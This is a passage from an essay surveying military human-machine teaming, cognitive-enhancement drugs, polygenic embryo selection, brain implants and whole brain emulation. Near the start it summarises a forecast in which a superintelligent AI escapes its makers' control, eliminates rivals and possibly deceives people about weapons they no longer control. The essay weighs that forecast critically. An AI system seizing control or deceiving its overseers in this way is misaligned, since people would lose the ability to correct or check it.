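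1. Narrow AI assists human operators, who remain in the loop and make most decisions for another decade or two.
2. Hypersonic missiles and drone swarms leave too little time for approval, so people move onto the loop and later "behind" it, where they trail after decisions they can't follow.
3. Developers build an AI as capable as a person at any task. Citing Bostrom, Zweibelson gives this a 10% chance by 2030 and a 90% chance by 2100.
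4. That AI quickly improves itself into a superintelligence.
5. Rival states race to get there first. The winning system escapes its makers' control, stops its competitors and becomes the singleton. People are now "under the loop", as its wards or its victims.

The paradox in his title is that nobody could predict what such a system would do. It might end war, start a nuclear war to eliminate its rivals, or let people believe they still controlled weapons that no longer worked. In *Whale Songs*, he tentatively dates the last stage to between 2075 and 2100 but allows that it could be centuries away. The name *Whale Songs* comes from Elon Musk's remark that human speech would sound to a fast AI like the slow calls of whales.

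Zweibelson presents these steps to stimulate military debate, and they are not equally well supported. Armies have already taken part of the second step. He assumes the fourth, the intelligence explosion, without discussing whether returns to research are high enough or how long each round of improvement would take. The fifth is the weakest, because a very intelligent system does not command an army unless people give it weapons, money or access, or it takes them. Zweibelson says that the path from a singleton's arrival to its full control needs further research.

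The head of the US Army Futures Command asked a group of War College students which uses of human-machine teaming would be feasible, useful and ethically acceptable by 2040. The students called themselves Team Singularity, but their forecast is much more modest than a singularity. Adams and colleagues think it "highly likely" (a probability of 71% to 85%) that people will remain in the loop through 2030 and that command systems will work mostly with people on the loop by 2040. Artificial agents would replace or assist many of a commander's staff officers, who would no longer all sit in one headquarters. The students claimed only moderate confidence, which seems right because they had about seven months, were not specialists and measured some of the trends by averaging their own scores.

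### Soldiers who keep up

Zweibelson allows one way for people to stay in the loop, which is human augmentation. He suggests that an ordinary soldier might control three or four combat systems effectively, while one with cybernetic implants might control 300 to 400. These figures are illustrative, not measured.

If each of 400 systems needs one decision a minute, the soldier has 0.15 seconds for each, less than the roughly quarter-second people take to react to a flash of light. An implant that only carried the soldier's commands faster would not be enough. The implant would have to speed up thought itself, or the machines would have to make nearly all the decisions, which would put the soldier back on the loop.

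Even if the enhancement worked, enhanced soldiers would still displace ordinary ones. Zweibelson also wonders whether intelligent machines could become so lethal that no human, however enhanced, would dare enter a battlefield.

British and German defence planners argue for augmentation without relying on a singularity. Their report, *Human Augmentation* (UK Ministry of Defence, 2021), is not official policy in either country. It describes people as both central to war and its "weakest link". It predicts that the winners of future wars will be those who best combine people with machines, not those with the most advanced technology, and calls augmentation the "binding agent" between people and machines.

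The planners rate gene editing and brain interfaces as the most transformative methods but among the least mature. Their cheapest recommendation is to monitor soldiers individually and improve their sleep, nutrition and hydration. Armies have long tried cruder methods, and the Arms Control Association's *Human Augmentation and Nuclear Risk* mentions opioids and amphetamines used in battle. Better sleep would probably reduce mistakes late in a long shift, but it can't turn a four-second decision into a one-second one, so the planners' near-term advice doesn't solve the problem of speed in human-machine teams.

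More contentiously, the planners argue that countries may have to use augmentation or lose influence and security to those that do. UK Strategic Command (2021), the planners' own command, made the same point in a blog post about the paper and compared augmentation with cyber warfare. The campaign group Drone Wars called the paper "disturbing" in its summary, *MoD report urges embrace of human augmentation to fully exploit drones* (2021). Neither the comparison with cyber warfare nor the campaigners' alarm shows that augmented troops would fight better.

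### Which decisions are too fast

Close defence against rockets and missiles is the clearest case. Kania noted in 2017 that air defence and ship-based missile defence were already highly automated. Hypersonic missiles shorten the time to respond mainly when radar detects them late. At five times the speed of sound, a missile takes about ten minutes to travel 1,000 kilometres but only about a minute to travel the last 100.

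Cyber defence may be similar. Adams and colleagues cite Alexander Kott, who chaired a NATO research group on the subject, as saying that soldiers in the field will have neither the skill nor the time to defend their own networks.

Air combat also rewards quick reactions. In a 2020 simulator contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, an AI pilot beat an experienced human F-16 pilot 5–0. The AI had perfect information about its opponent's position, which it would not have in a real aircraft. In 2023 the US Air Force flew an AI-controlled jet against a crewed F-16, and the safety pilots on board the AI-controlled jet did not have to take over. These results are good evidence that software can fly a dogfight, but much weaker evidence that it can judge whether a fight is warranted.

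Planning an operation is different because thinking is only part of the cycle. Suppose a unit needs 2 hours to plan, 1 hour for its commander to decide and 7 hours to move into position. If software makes the planning instantaneous, the cycle shrinks from 10 hours to 8. Removing the commander as well would save one more hour, making the cycle only 14% faster. If robotic vehicles then cut the movement to 1 hour, the cycle takes 2 hours with the commander and 1 without, so removing the commander doubles its speed. The pressure to take people out of the loop therefore grows as machines speed up everything else.

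US Air Force experiments in 2025 reproduced the planning half of this example. Software produced ten possible plans in about eight seconds, while human staff took about 16 minutes for three. An officer involved said that not all the software's plans were workable, though the Air Force later reported better results from its best software. Someone still had to judge the plans, so the software made drafting faster but gave the commander more options to consider.

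The war in Ukraine shows another reason for autonomy: jamming can cut a drone's radio link to its operator. Adams and colleagues cite a 2023 report that developers there had built drones able to find and attack targets without supervision. Many other drones use AI only for the last part of the flight, when software steers towards a target the operator has chosen if the link is lost. These drones would need autonomy however quickly their operators could think. Competition has also produced ways to keep operators in control, such as the drones both armies fly that trail a fibre-optic cable, which jamming can't block.

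A person with the authority to stop an attack may still fail to do so. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery classified a returning British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The crew fired and killed both airmen. Less than two weeks later, another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy jet and killed its pilot. Over-reliance on machines can undermine human control as easily when a person must approve each attack ("in the loop") as when a person supervises and can intervene ("on the loop").

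### Law, trust and competition

The law of armed conflict requires attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians and forbids attacks that would cause civilian harm excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. Better sensors may help with the first rule. A more accurate machine can inform judgements under the second but cannot settle them alone, because they depend on what an attack is meant to achieve and how much harm that aim can justify. Someone also has to answer for a wrongful attack, and Zweibelson asks whether that would be the weapon, its programmers or its operators.

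Since 2012, US policy has required that autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can satisfy this by choosing where, when and against what kind of target a system may fire, without a person approving every shot. In close defence, this may be the only human judgement that has any effect, because it is the only one anyone has time to make carefully.

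There are also practical reasons to keep people involved. An enemy can try to deceive a system that always reacts the same way, and two automated defences could escalate a clash before either government understood what had happened. Kania warns that mistakes in complex AI systems are nearly inevitable. Adams and colleagues identify trust as the main constraint and worry that soldiers may trust a system too little or too much.

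The usual reply is that competition will erode these restraints. Zweibelson expects people to keep only the most catastrophic decisions, and perhaps to give up even those once an adversary signals that it has handed them to a superior AI. He thinks a ban is unlikely because humanity has no record of preventing this kind of danger. Yet in *Whale Songs* he credits the anti-nuclear movement with inspiring many countries that could have built nuclear weapons to defer building them.

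Much of the evidence for the race consists of each side's fears about the other. The British and German planners write that potential adversaries will not share their ethical and legal limits. The War College students say that US adversaries have already used lethal autonomous weapons indiscriminately, but expect ethics and the law of war to limit US use. Kania found that Chinese officers closely followed US programmes and feared falling a generation behind. These fears can produce a race even if nobody has shown that removing people wins battles. Adams and colleagues put the chance of enforceable international rules on AI by 2035 at 31% to 45%.

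Competition is likely to erode human control fastest where delay is most dangerous and a mistake does the least harm. A ship that waits to fire at an incoming object may sink, whereas firing at a decoy only wastes ammunition. A mistaken nuclear launch, by contrast, would be catastrophic. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, which gives a person limited but sufficient time to question a computer's warning. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a satellite warning of American missiles was false.

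In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement does not provide for inspections, and a state that feared losing its missiles in a first strike might still be tempted to automate its response. But it shows that rivals can accept a limit when neither expects to gain much from breaking it. They will find it harder to agree on limits for rocket defences and drone swarms, where a delay of a few seconds can be fatal.

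## Raising human intelligence by drugs, genes and brain implants

Zweibelson's enhanced soldier would need an implant that speeds up thought, and nobody has built one. The methods in use or testing in 2026 do much less. Some drugs sharpen attention for a few hours. Genetic screening lets parents choose among embryos, which may affect the next generation but not today's adults. Brain implants let paralysed people control computers but have not made anyone think better.

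Researchers usually express these gains in standard deviations. On IQ tests one standard deviation is 15 points by design, so a gain of 0.2 standard deviations would be 3 points.

### Drugs and electrical stimulation

Healthy people who take medicines to think better mostly choose modafinil, methylphenidate (sold as Ritalin) or d-amphetamine. Doctors prescribe modafinil for narcolepsy, which makes people fall asleep during the day, and the other two mainly for attention disorders. Methylphenidate and d-amphetamine raise the levels of dopamine and norepinephrine, which carry signals between brain cells. Modafinil acts more weakly on dopamine. Nobody knows exactly how any of them would improve a healthy person's thinking.

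Roberts, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?*, pooled 47 studies in which healthy, rested adults took modafinil, methylphenidate, d-amphetamine or a placebo before taking mental tests. Modafinil improved results by 0.12 standard deviations on average. Methylphenidate improved them by 0.21, which would move an average person to about the 58th percentile of the placebo group. D-amphetamine had no measurable effect. Methylphenidate helped most with recalling information (0.43) and sustaining attention (0.42).

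These results come from single doses, given mostly to people in their twenties, so they are a poor guide to the effects of taking a drug throughout a degree or a career. They are also much smaller than earlier estimates. *Pills or Push-Ups?*, a 2015 review, cites a 2010 meta-analysis by Repantis and colleagues in which methylphenidate had an effect size of 1.4, enough to move an average person to the 92nd percentile. Roberts and colleagues had far more data, and they criticise the 2010 analysis for not separating different mental abilities properly. Even with the larger figure, the 2015 review concluded that drugs work no better than sleep, exercise or computer training.

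Modafinil helps people more when they have missed a night's sleep, so it is useful to a tired soldier or surgeon, but it mostly restores abilities lost to tiredness. Repantis and colleagues also concluded that these drugs may lead people to overestimate how well they are performing. This is a particular problem for someone who checks an AI system's answers, because a checker who becomes more confident without becoming more accurate will overrule more correct answers.

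Another approach is to pass a weak electric current through the scalp, which slightly changes how readily the brain cells underneath fire. In 2015 Jared Horvath and colleagues pooled studies of single sessions in healthy people and found no reliable effect on thinking. Other researchers criticised how the team had grouped the studies, but the evidence for stimulation is still weaker than that for methylphenidate.

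### How choosing an embryo could raise IQ

A clinic performing in vitro fertilisation (IVF) usually creates several embryos. It can take a few cells from each, read their DNA and calculate a polygenic score. Researchers build this score from a genome-wide association study, which looks for genetic variants that are slightly more common in people with, for example, higher test results. To score an embryo, the clinic counts its copies of each variant, multiplies each count by the strength of that variant's association and adds up the results. Thousands of variants affect intelligence, nearly all very slightly.

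If the parents implant the embryo with the highest score, the expected gain over an unselected embryo is:

gain in IQ points = 15 × √½ × r × m

- The factor √½ is there because brothers and sisters inherit from the same two parents, so the scores of siblings have only half the variance found in the whole population.
- *r* is the correlation between the score and IQ. Its square is the share of the variation in IQ that the score explains, so a score has to explain four times as much to double the gain.
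- *m* is how far the best of *n* embryos is expected to stand above their average, in standard deviations. It is 0.56 for two embryos, 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten, 2.51 for a hundred and 3.24 for a thousand.

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom simulated embryo selection for 10 million couples in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014). According to Interweave Consulting's *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), they estimated that choosing the best of ten embryos would raise IQ by an average of 11.5 points. They assumed that the predictable part of IQ varies among siblings with a standard deviation of 7.5 points, which corresponds to a genetic score that explains half of all the variation in IQ.

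In *Screening human embryos for polygenic traits has limited utility*, Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019) simulated embryos from the DNA of 500 random pairs of people and ranked them with a genetic score that explained 4.3% of the variation in intelligence. The average predicted gain from choosing the highest-scoring embryo was about 3 IQ points with ten embryos and 2.5 with five, the typical yield of an IVF cycle.

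Scores have improved since. In September 2026 Nucleus Genomics, an American start-up, announced a model that it said could "optimize embryo DNA for 14 IQ points". According to Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026), a reposted article, the 14 points are the expected gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring of ten embryos. Few parents would otherwise have picked the lowest, and the expected gain over an average embryo is half as large, about 7 points with ten embryos and about 5 with five. Nucleus says its score explains about 19% of the variation in underlying ability between siblings, and the formula gives the same gains with that figure.

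Two other sources estimate the most that a score of this kind could explain. The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a sceptical blog post on genetics, puts it at 14%, based on a large study of siblings. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a more optimistic cost-benefit analysis, puts it at a third. The table applies the formula to all five figures.

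| Score | Variation in IQ explained | Gain from best of 5 | Gain from best of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karavani and colleagues, 2019 | 4.3% | 2.6 | 3.4 |
| The Infinitesimal's upper limit | 14% | 4.6 | 6.1 |
| Nucleus's claim, 2026 | 19% | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Upper limit in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* | 33% | 7.1 | 9.4 |
| Shulman and Bostrom's assumption | 50% | 8.7 | 11.5 |

Nucleus claims to have passed a limit that The Infinitesimal considered impossible to pass. Much of the conflict probably comes from how the two measure intelligence. Nucleus tested its score on a short quiz of verbal and numerical reasoning, and the results of people who take that quiz twice have a correlation of only about 0.6. The company adjusted for this noise. Without an adjustment of that size, its 19% falls to 11% or 12%, below the limit. Adjusting is reasonable, since genes affect a child's ability and not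 luck on one test, but it assumes that the quiz measures general intelligence.

Nucleus also says that its score captures about 62% of the effect of common genetic variants. If so, a score that captured all of it would raise the gain from choosing the best of ten embryos from 7 points to only about 9. Reaching Shulman and Bostrom's 11.5 would also require predicting the effects of rare variants.

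### What seven points would be worth

A gain of seven IQ points would matter across a whole population, since it is roughly what the Flynn effect used to add to average scores in 23 years. The benefit to one family is much less certain. If siblings' adult IQs vary with a standard deviation of 11 to 13 points, a child from the top-scoring of ten embryos would have a higher IQ than an unselected sibling about two times in three, compared with one time in two by chance. The Infinitesimal notes that one person's results on two IQ tests a month apart differ by 8 points on average.

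Karavani and colleagues checked a similar prediction in families with up to 20 grown children. The child with the highest score for height was the tallest in only a quarter of the families, though that score explained about 25% of the variation in height, more than Nucleus claims for IQ. A week before Nucleus announced its new model, the US advertising industry's watchdog recommended that the company stop implying that it can accurately tell which embryo will be the smartest. Nucleus said it would appeal. The watchdog's objection and the company's arithmetic can both be right, because choosing embryos by score can raise IQ on average even if the chosen embryo is usually not the smartest.

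The gain also shrinks in practice. Ten healthy embryos is optimistic, and the top-scoring one may not lead to a pregnancy. Using Nucleus's figures, the gain from the second-best of ten is about 4.6 points. Parents who choose by intelligence also give up choosing by disease risk or by the embryo's appearance, which clinics use to judge its chances of leading to a pregnancy.

Doctors have mostly advised against the practice. In December 2025 the American Society for Reproductive Medicine called polygenic screening unproven and said clinics should not use it yet. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening*, a 2026 study of breast cancer scores, reached a similar conclusion about screening for disease, partly because scores work less well within families and nobody has fully tested them in embryos. But Nucleus was still selling predictions of intelligence in December 2026, according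 to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing*.

Only about one in forty American births follows IVF. If all of those parents chose the best of five embryos with Nucleus's score, the average IQ of that year's babies would rise by less than 0.2 points. Families who can pay would get nearly all of the benefit. Nucleus tested its score on people of European ancestry, and such scores generally predict less well for everyone else, so subsidising IVF would not make access equal. Children selected in 2026 will not be able to do research until at least their twenties, so any effect on science would come around 2050.

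### Many generations in a laboratory

Shulman and Bostrom thought that selection alone would probably have significant but not drastic effects over 50 years. They expected far more from a technique called **iterated embryo selection**, which would fit many generations into the time that one child takes to grow up:

1. Scientists create embryos and pick those with the best scores.
2. They take stem cells from these embryos and turn them into sperm and eggs, in six months or less.
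3. They combine the sperm and eggs to make new embryos.
4. They repeat the process until the genetic changes are large, and only then does anyone become pregnant.

Five rounds would take about two and a half years. If each round added 11.5 points, the total gain would be about 58 points, or about 36 with Nucleus's score. Both figures are probably too high, because each round uses up some of the variation that the next one needs. Researchers also derive the scores from ordinary people, so nobody knows whether the scores would work for genomes far outside the normal range.

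One of the family studies that The Infinitesimal reviews found a correlation of −0.59 between the genetic effects on a child's IQ from the child's own DNA and those from its parents' DNA. Taken literally, variants that raise a person's own IQ would tend to hold back the IQ of that person's children. According to The Infinitesimal, hidden errors in the data are a more likely explanation. Either way, it is risky to assume that gains would simply add up over generations.

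In *New Paper* (2013), a post on Shulman and Bostrom's work, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute called iterated selection perhaps the only way of raising human intelligence, apart from brain emulation, that could greatly change how well people handle advanced AI. The institute was unsure whether the change would be for the better, since smarter people might be wiser about AI but might also build it sooner. Biologists have bred mice from eggs grown from stem cells, but nobody has announced a human birth from such eggs. Children born through iterated selection would be less closely related to the couple raising them, because scientists would need many donors to avoid inbreeding.

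### Editing embryos

Choosing among more embryos soon yields little extra gain. *How to Make Superbabies*, an essay that argues for stronger techniques, estimates that selecting the best of ten embryos adds about 6 IQ points, the best of a hundred 10.5 and the best of two hundred 11.5. Germline editing avoids this limit by changing an embryo's DNA, and the child and its descendants inherit the change.

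In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited with CRISPR at the embryo stage to make them resistant to HIV. He targeted one gene, but intelligence depends on thousands. If each successful edit added a tenth of an IQ point, scientists would have to make about 70 such edits in one embryo to match the gain from choosing the best of ten embryos by Nucleus's score.

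Editors would also have to know which variants to change. An association study usually identifies a stretch of DNA, not the exact variant responsible. Embryo selection doesn't require this knowledge because siblings inherit whole stretches, but editing the wrong variant in the right stretch achieves nothing. Every edit also risks unintended changes elsewhere in the genome.

Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight, which sells embryo screening, said in SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease* that editing many genes at once "may be quite a few years away". His company gains if parents choose screening over editing, but the technical obstacles are real. US law is also an obstacle, because Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) since 2015 from considering applications to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo.

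### What brain implants read and write

Brain cells communicate with small electrical pulses. An implant reads the brain by detecting pulses from cells near its electrodes, and writes to it by sending in currents that trigger pulses.

Neuralink, which Elon Musk co-founded in 2016, makes the best-known implant. A surgical robot inserts thin threads carrying electrodes into the motor cortex, which controls movement. Software learns which patterns of activity go with which intended movements and turns the patterns into commands for a computer. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), which summarises the company's publications, reports that the user at first tries to move a hand to steer the cursor, but after a few minutes the cursor simply goes where the user wants it.

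Neuralink implanted its first patient, Noland Arbaugh, in January 2024. Some of the implant's threads pulled out of his brain within weeks, and engineers had to change the software before he regained control of his computer cursor. The company then altered its methods and says the signal was better in 18 of the next 20 participants. It had 21 participants in four countries by the end of January 2026 and reports no serious side effects from the device. No health authority has approved it for general use.

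Neuralink has implanted its device in far fewer people than Musk forecast. In 2024 he predicted about a thousand patients by 2026, according to Clubic's *Elon Musk promet de rendre la vue aux aveugles*. The company had implanted 12 people by September 2025 and added about two a month over the following winter. At that pace, it would need some 40 years to reach a thousand.

The range of uses has grown faster. In July 2026 Neuralink showed a participant steering an electric wheelchair and adjusting its seat, according to *420亿估值背后* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体. Another participant, who cannot speak, used his implant to call his wife in a synthetic voice and to instruct Grok, an AI agent. The software automatically detected when he wanted to speak. CHIP's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026) notes that Neuralink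 had tested these features with only one person and published no figures on their speed, accuracy or reliability.

Synchron, an American company, threads its electrodes into a blood vessel next to the motor cortex, which avoids opening the skull. It implanted its device in ten people in its early trials. The signal is coarser than that from electrodes placed in the brain tissue, because Synchron's electrodes sit further from the cells. University researchers have worked with electrodes that penetrate the brain for about two decades. In 2023 a Stanford team reported that a woman who could no longer speak clearly had produced 62 words a minute by attempting to speak, though the software got about one word in four wrong.

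Writing to the cortex is less advanced than reading from it. Neuralink's planned implant for blind people, Blindsight, would turn camera images into pulses in the visual cortex, but according to Clubic the company has tested it only in monkeys. Cochlear implants, which are simpler and stimulate the hearing nerve, have existed for decades and have helped hundreds of thousands of deaf people. People with normal hearing don't want one because it would make their hearing worse.

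### Bit rates, speech and typing

Engineers rate a cursor by how many bits of information the user can transmit per second. Picking one target out of a thousand conveys about 10 bits, so someone who picks one correctly every second transmits about 10 bits per second. Neuralink says able-bodied people with a mouse average 8 to 10 and that several of its participants have reached this range. One of them, Nick, passed 10 in his first week.

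Nick therefore did slightly better than an average mouse user, a remarkable result for a paralysed man. This does not show that implants can outperform a healthy body, because practised mouse users also beat the average and healthy people can also type and speak.

The table uses text for a broader comparison. It counts five characters to a word and uses the rough estimate that each character of ordinary English carries one bit, since readers can guess much of what comes next. The figures for people without implants are typical, but individuals differ a lot.

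| Method | Words per minute | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Neuralink, fastest typing with imagined finger movements | 40 | 3.3 |
| Stanford implant, attempted speech | 62 | about 5, before errors |
| Ordinary typing | about 45 | about 4 |
| Conversation | about 150 | about 12 |
| Silent reading | about 240 | about 20 |

These bits are not equivalent to those in the cursor test, because the cursor's targets are random and ordinary sentences are partly predictable. In the table, implants already match ordinary typing but are much slower than speech. That is an enormous gain for someone who can neither type nor speak, but a healthy person would have brain surgery and end up communicating more slowly than by talking.

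### Doubts about going further

Bostrom doubted in *Superintelligence* that healthy people would gain much from implants. The eye already sends the brain nearly 10 million bits per second, and a large part of the brain specialises in interpreting them. People can read anything on the internet without an implant, but understanding it slows them down. Sending the brain more data would therefore help little unless engineers also upgraded the parts that interpret it, or replaced the brain altogether, as advocates of uploading propose. He added that surgery carries risks such as infection and bleeding, which healthy people have less reason to accept.

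Musk's answer concerns the other direction. He hopes implants will eventually let people send information faster than they can speak or type. In *The Merge*, Vance's *LIFE* cover story about Arbaugh, Musk also expects humans and machines eventually to become one. The table partly supports him, because people read several times faster than they type. But people can already dictate to a computer at conversational speed, so an implant faster than speech would help only those who compose their thoughts faster than they can say them. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister of Caltech estimated in 2024 that people think and act at only about 10 bits per second in tasks from typing to memory contests, which suggests that few could use a faster channel.

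AI agents further weaken the case for faster output. A ten-word instruction takes 15 seconds at 40 words a minute and 4 seconds in speech. If it sets off an hour of machine work, the 11 seconds saved hardly matter. The slow part is deciding what to ask for and judging the result, as it was for the code reviewers in He's study, and no implant has sped up either task.

Neuralink's engineers can reply that the technology is young and improves with data. *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours*, in The News International, reports that the company trained software on recordings that participants had built up over two years. Engineers moved a model from one participant to another, kept 99% of it unchanged and still beat the second person's existing software. If brains are similar enough for this to keep working, each new patient could start with software trained on everyone else's recordings.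 The company also claimed a new performance record in October 2026, though the article gives no figure. These results are good evidence that software will read intended movements better, but not that implants will help users decide better what to do.

Hanson has raised the more general doubt that the easy gains run out, as in Thorstad's fishing pond analogy. Embryo selection follows this pattern. With Nucleus's score, choosing among ten embryos adds about 7 points, and having another 990 to choose from adds only about 8 more. Implants may follow it too, since a paralysed person starts with almost no control of a computer, while a healthy person can already control one at 8 to 10 bits per second.

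A supporter of augmentation could answer, as Kurzweil does about computing, that a new method takes over when an old one levels off. Iterated selection or large-scale editing might do this for embryo selection. For implants, the new method would be a device that improves memory or reasoning in healthy people, and none of the companies has reported testing one. Regulators would also weigh its risks differently, because a paralysed patient may accept brain surgery to be able to phone his wife, but a trial in healthy volunteers would need a benefit large enough to justify the same operation.

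## Uploading human minds

Drugs, embryo selection and brain implants all leave a living brain to do the thinking. Its neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a transistor can switch billions of times. In *Mind Uploading*, an extract from his singularity paper, Chalmers (2014) therefore concludes that people who want to match the speed and capacity of machines will probably have to give up the biological brain entirely. They could do this by uploading, which means copying or moving their minds to a computer.

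An uploaded person could run on faster chips, make backups and perhaps edit their own mind. Chalmers also bases his argument that people will eventually build human-level AI mainly on the possibility of copying a brain.

### How to copy a brain

The usual proposal for uploading a mind is whole brain emulation. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation reproduces what a system does, while an emulation also reproduces the internal causes. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the writer well, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably make one up. An emulation of the writer's brain would recall the memory or report that it was gone.

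Emulating a brain would take five steps:

1. Technicians preserve the brain with chemicals after death and stain it with heavy metals, which show up under an electron microscope.
2. A machine cuts the brain into slices tens of nanometres thick (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre), and the microscope photographs each one.
3. Software lines up the images, follows every neuron from slice to slice and finds the synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals to another. People correct its mistakes. The result is a wiring diagram called a connectome.
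4. Researchers give each neuron and synapse an equation for how it responds to incoming signals.
5. A computer runs all the equations together and exchanges signals with a real or simulated body.

To emulate a whole brain, researchers would need to know how its parts behave and connect, but not how it produces thought. Sandberg and Bostrom's main assumption is that below some level of detail, the specifics stop mattering. Someone who emulates an old computer, for example, can ignore its electric currents, because only the bits affect the result. Sandberg and Bostrom concede that whole brain emulation is infeasible if the brain has no such level.

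Most participants at the 2007 workshop thought the right level of detail lay between a network of simple firing neurons and a model that also tracks the chemistry inside each cell. The table gives the estimates for a human brain running in real time, with two dates for when $1 million would buy enough processing power, one based on a fast trend in the price of computing and the other on a slow trend.

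| What the model tracks | Memory (terabytes) | Operations per second | Fast trend | Slow trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firing of each neuron | 8,000 | 10^18 | 2019 | 2042 |
| Electrical state of each part of a neuron | 10,000 | 10^22 | 2033 | 2068 |
| Chemical concentrations as well | 1 million | 10^25 | 2044 | 2087 |
| Every molecule | 3 × 10^14 | 10^43 | 2111 | 2201 |

The first row is probably too low. Sandberg and Bostrom assume 10^15 connections, 10 operations per connection and 1,000 updates a second, which multiply to 10^19 operations a second.

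Their slow trend has held up better than their fast one. For a budget of $1 billion, they subtract about 19 years from the slow dates and 11 from the fast ones, so a machine capable of 10^18 operations per second should have arrived around 2023 on the slow trend or 2008 on the fast one. The first supercomputer to reach that speed, Frontier in Tennessee, did so in 2022 and cost roughly $600 million. On the slow trend, $1 billion would buy enough processing for the second row around 2049 and for the third around 2068.

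Memory may be a tighter limit than speed. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a simple model of a mouse brain needs about 10^14 operations per second, which a single advanced chip can supply. They estimate that it also needs 1 to 2 terabytes of memory, but the largest chips hold 288 gigabytes. The model would therefore have to be spread over at least four to seven chips, and the connections between them would slow it down.

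### What researchers have mapped

The first complete wiring diagram of a nervous system was of the worm *C. elegans*, published in 1986. According to International Business Times Australia's *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain*, the researchers bought a computer for the job in the early 1970s, found it far too weak and traced the neurons by hand on photographic prints.

The fruit fly came next, when a consortium led from Princeton published a map of a female's brain in 2024. Volunteers and scientists had spent 33 person-years correcting the software's tracing of the neurons. In June 2026, researchers at Harvard and Princeton added the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Mapped Every Neuron in a Fruit Fly*. A map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord followed in September, with 166,700 neurons according to WebWire's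 *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*.

| Animal | Neurons in total | Part mapped | Neurons in that part | Connections in that part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 302 | Whole nervous system | 302 | about 7,000 |
| Male fruit fly | 166,700 | Brain and nerve cord | 166,700 | over 300 million |
| Mouse | 70 million | 1 cubic millimetre of visual cortex | 120,000 | 523 million |
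| Human | 86 billion | 1 cubic millimetre of temporal cortex | 16,000 | about 150 million |

The figure of 300 million connections for the male fly comes from The New Indian Express' *Scientists map 300 million connections in fruit fly brain*. The usual figure for the female brain is about 50 million, but the difference probably reflects different ways of counting rather than more connections in the male brain. In the mouse and human samples, software found most of the connections, and people have checked only a small fraction of the neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues report 104 fully checked neurons in the human sample.

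The human sample is 0.00007% of a brain. Between the worm in 1986 and the female fly brain in 2024, the number of neurons in the largest complete map grew about 460-fold. At that pace, a map of a whole mouse brain would follow in the early 2060s and one of a human brain shortly after 2100. Better tracing software could bring both much sooner. The cost per neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the worm to about $100 for young zebrafish, whose maps are nearly complete. But even at $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and the images would fill at least 2 billion terabytes before compression.

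### What a wiring diagram leaves out

A connectome records which neurons connect and at how many points, but not how strongly or quickly a signal passes through each synapse, or how easily each cell fires, as the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*. Brains also depend on hormones and other chemicals that change the behaviour of whole groups of cells, and on synapses that strengthen or weaken with experience. Without those synaptic changes, an emulated person could not form new memories.

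Researchers can fill some of these gaps by recording living neurons. But nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once, and the most recorded in mice is about a million, roughly 1% of the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues expect mapping dead tissue to remain much easier than recording living brains. Emulating a human would therefore require inferring a cell's behavior from its structure, which nobody knows how to do reliably.

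In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues modelled about 140,000 fly neurons, giving every neuron identical properties and setting the strength of all connections with a single constant. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, it still produced the signals for feeding. This is good evidence that much of a fly's behaviour comes from its wiring. However, Mineault notes that fly brains are very alike, whereas learning shapes much more of the mammalian cortex. A person's memories are in the details that differ between brains, and a generic model leaves those details out.

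In March 2026 Michael Andregg, head of the start-up Eon Systems, appeared to confirm on social media that his company had uploaded a fruit fly. A video showed a virtual fly walking to food, stopping to clean its antennae and eating. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a more limited system. Shiu, who also works with Eon and co-wrote the Zanichelli report, supplied the brain model. The team connected it to an existing virtual body through a handful of neurons, choosing some of the settings by hand. Separate software, trained to imitate real flies, moved the legs. The model's vision barely affected what the fly did, and the model could not learn.

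Kenneth Hayworth, who co-founded the Brain Preservation Foundation and advised Eon, said he had told the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence, according to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, a rebuttal of Eon's claim, asks whether the model showed the signal that real flies use as an internal compass. The brain-emulation group Carboncopies responded by calling for agreed definitions and tests of success. Eon now calls the fly a first step but plans to emulate a mouse within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. Nobody has a complete map of a mouse brain, so the plan looks very unlikely to succeed on time.

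Researchers have had a wiring diagram of the 302 neurons in the worm *C. elegans* for forty years and have mapped about ten individuals, but the best models reproduce only some of its basic behaviours. This suggests that much work remains before a human mind could be uploaded.

### Would an upload be conscious?

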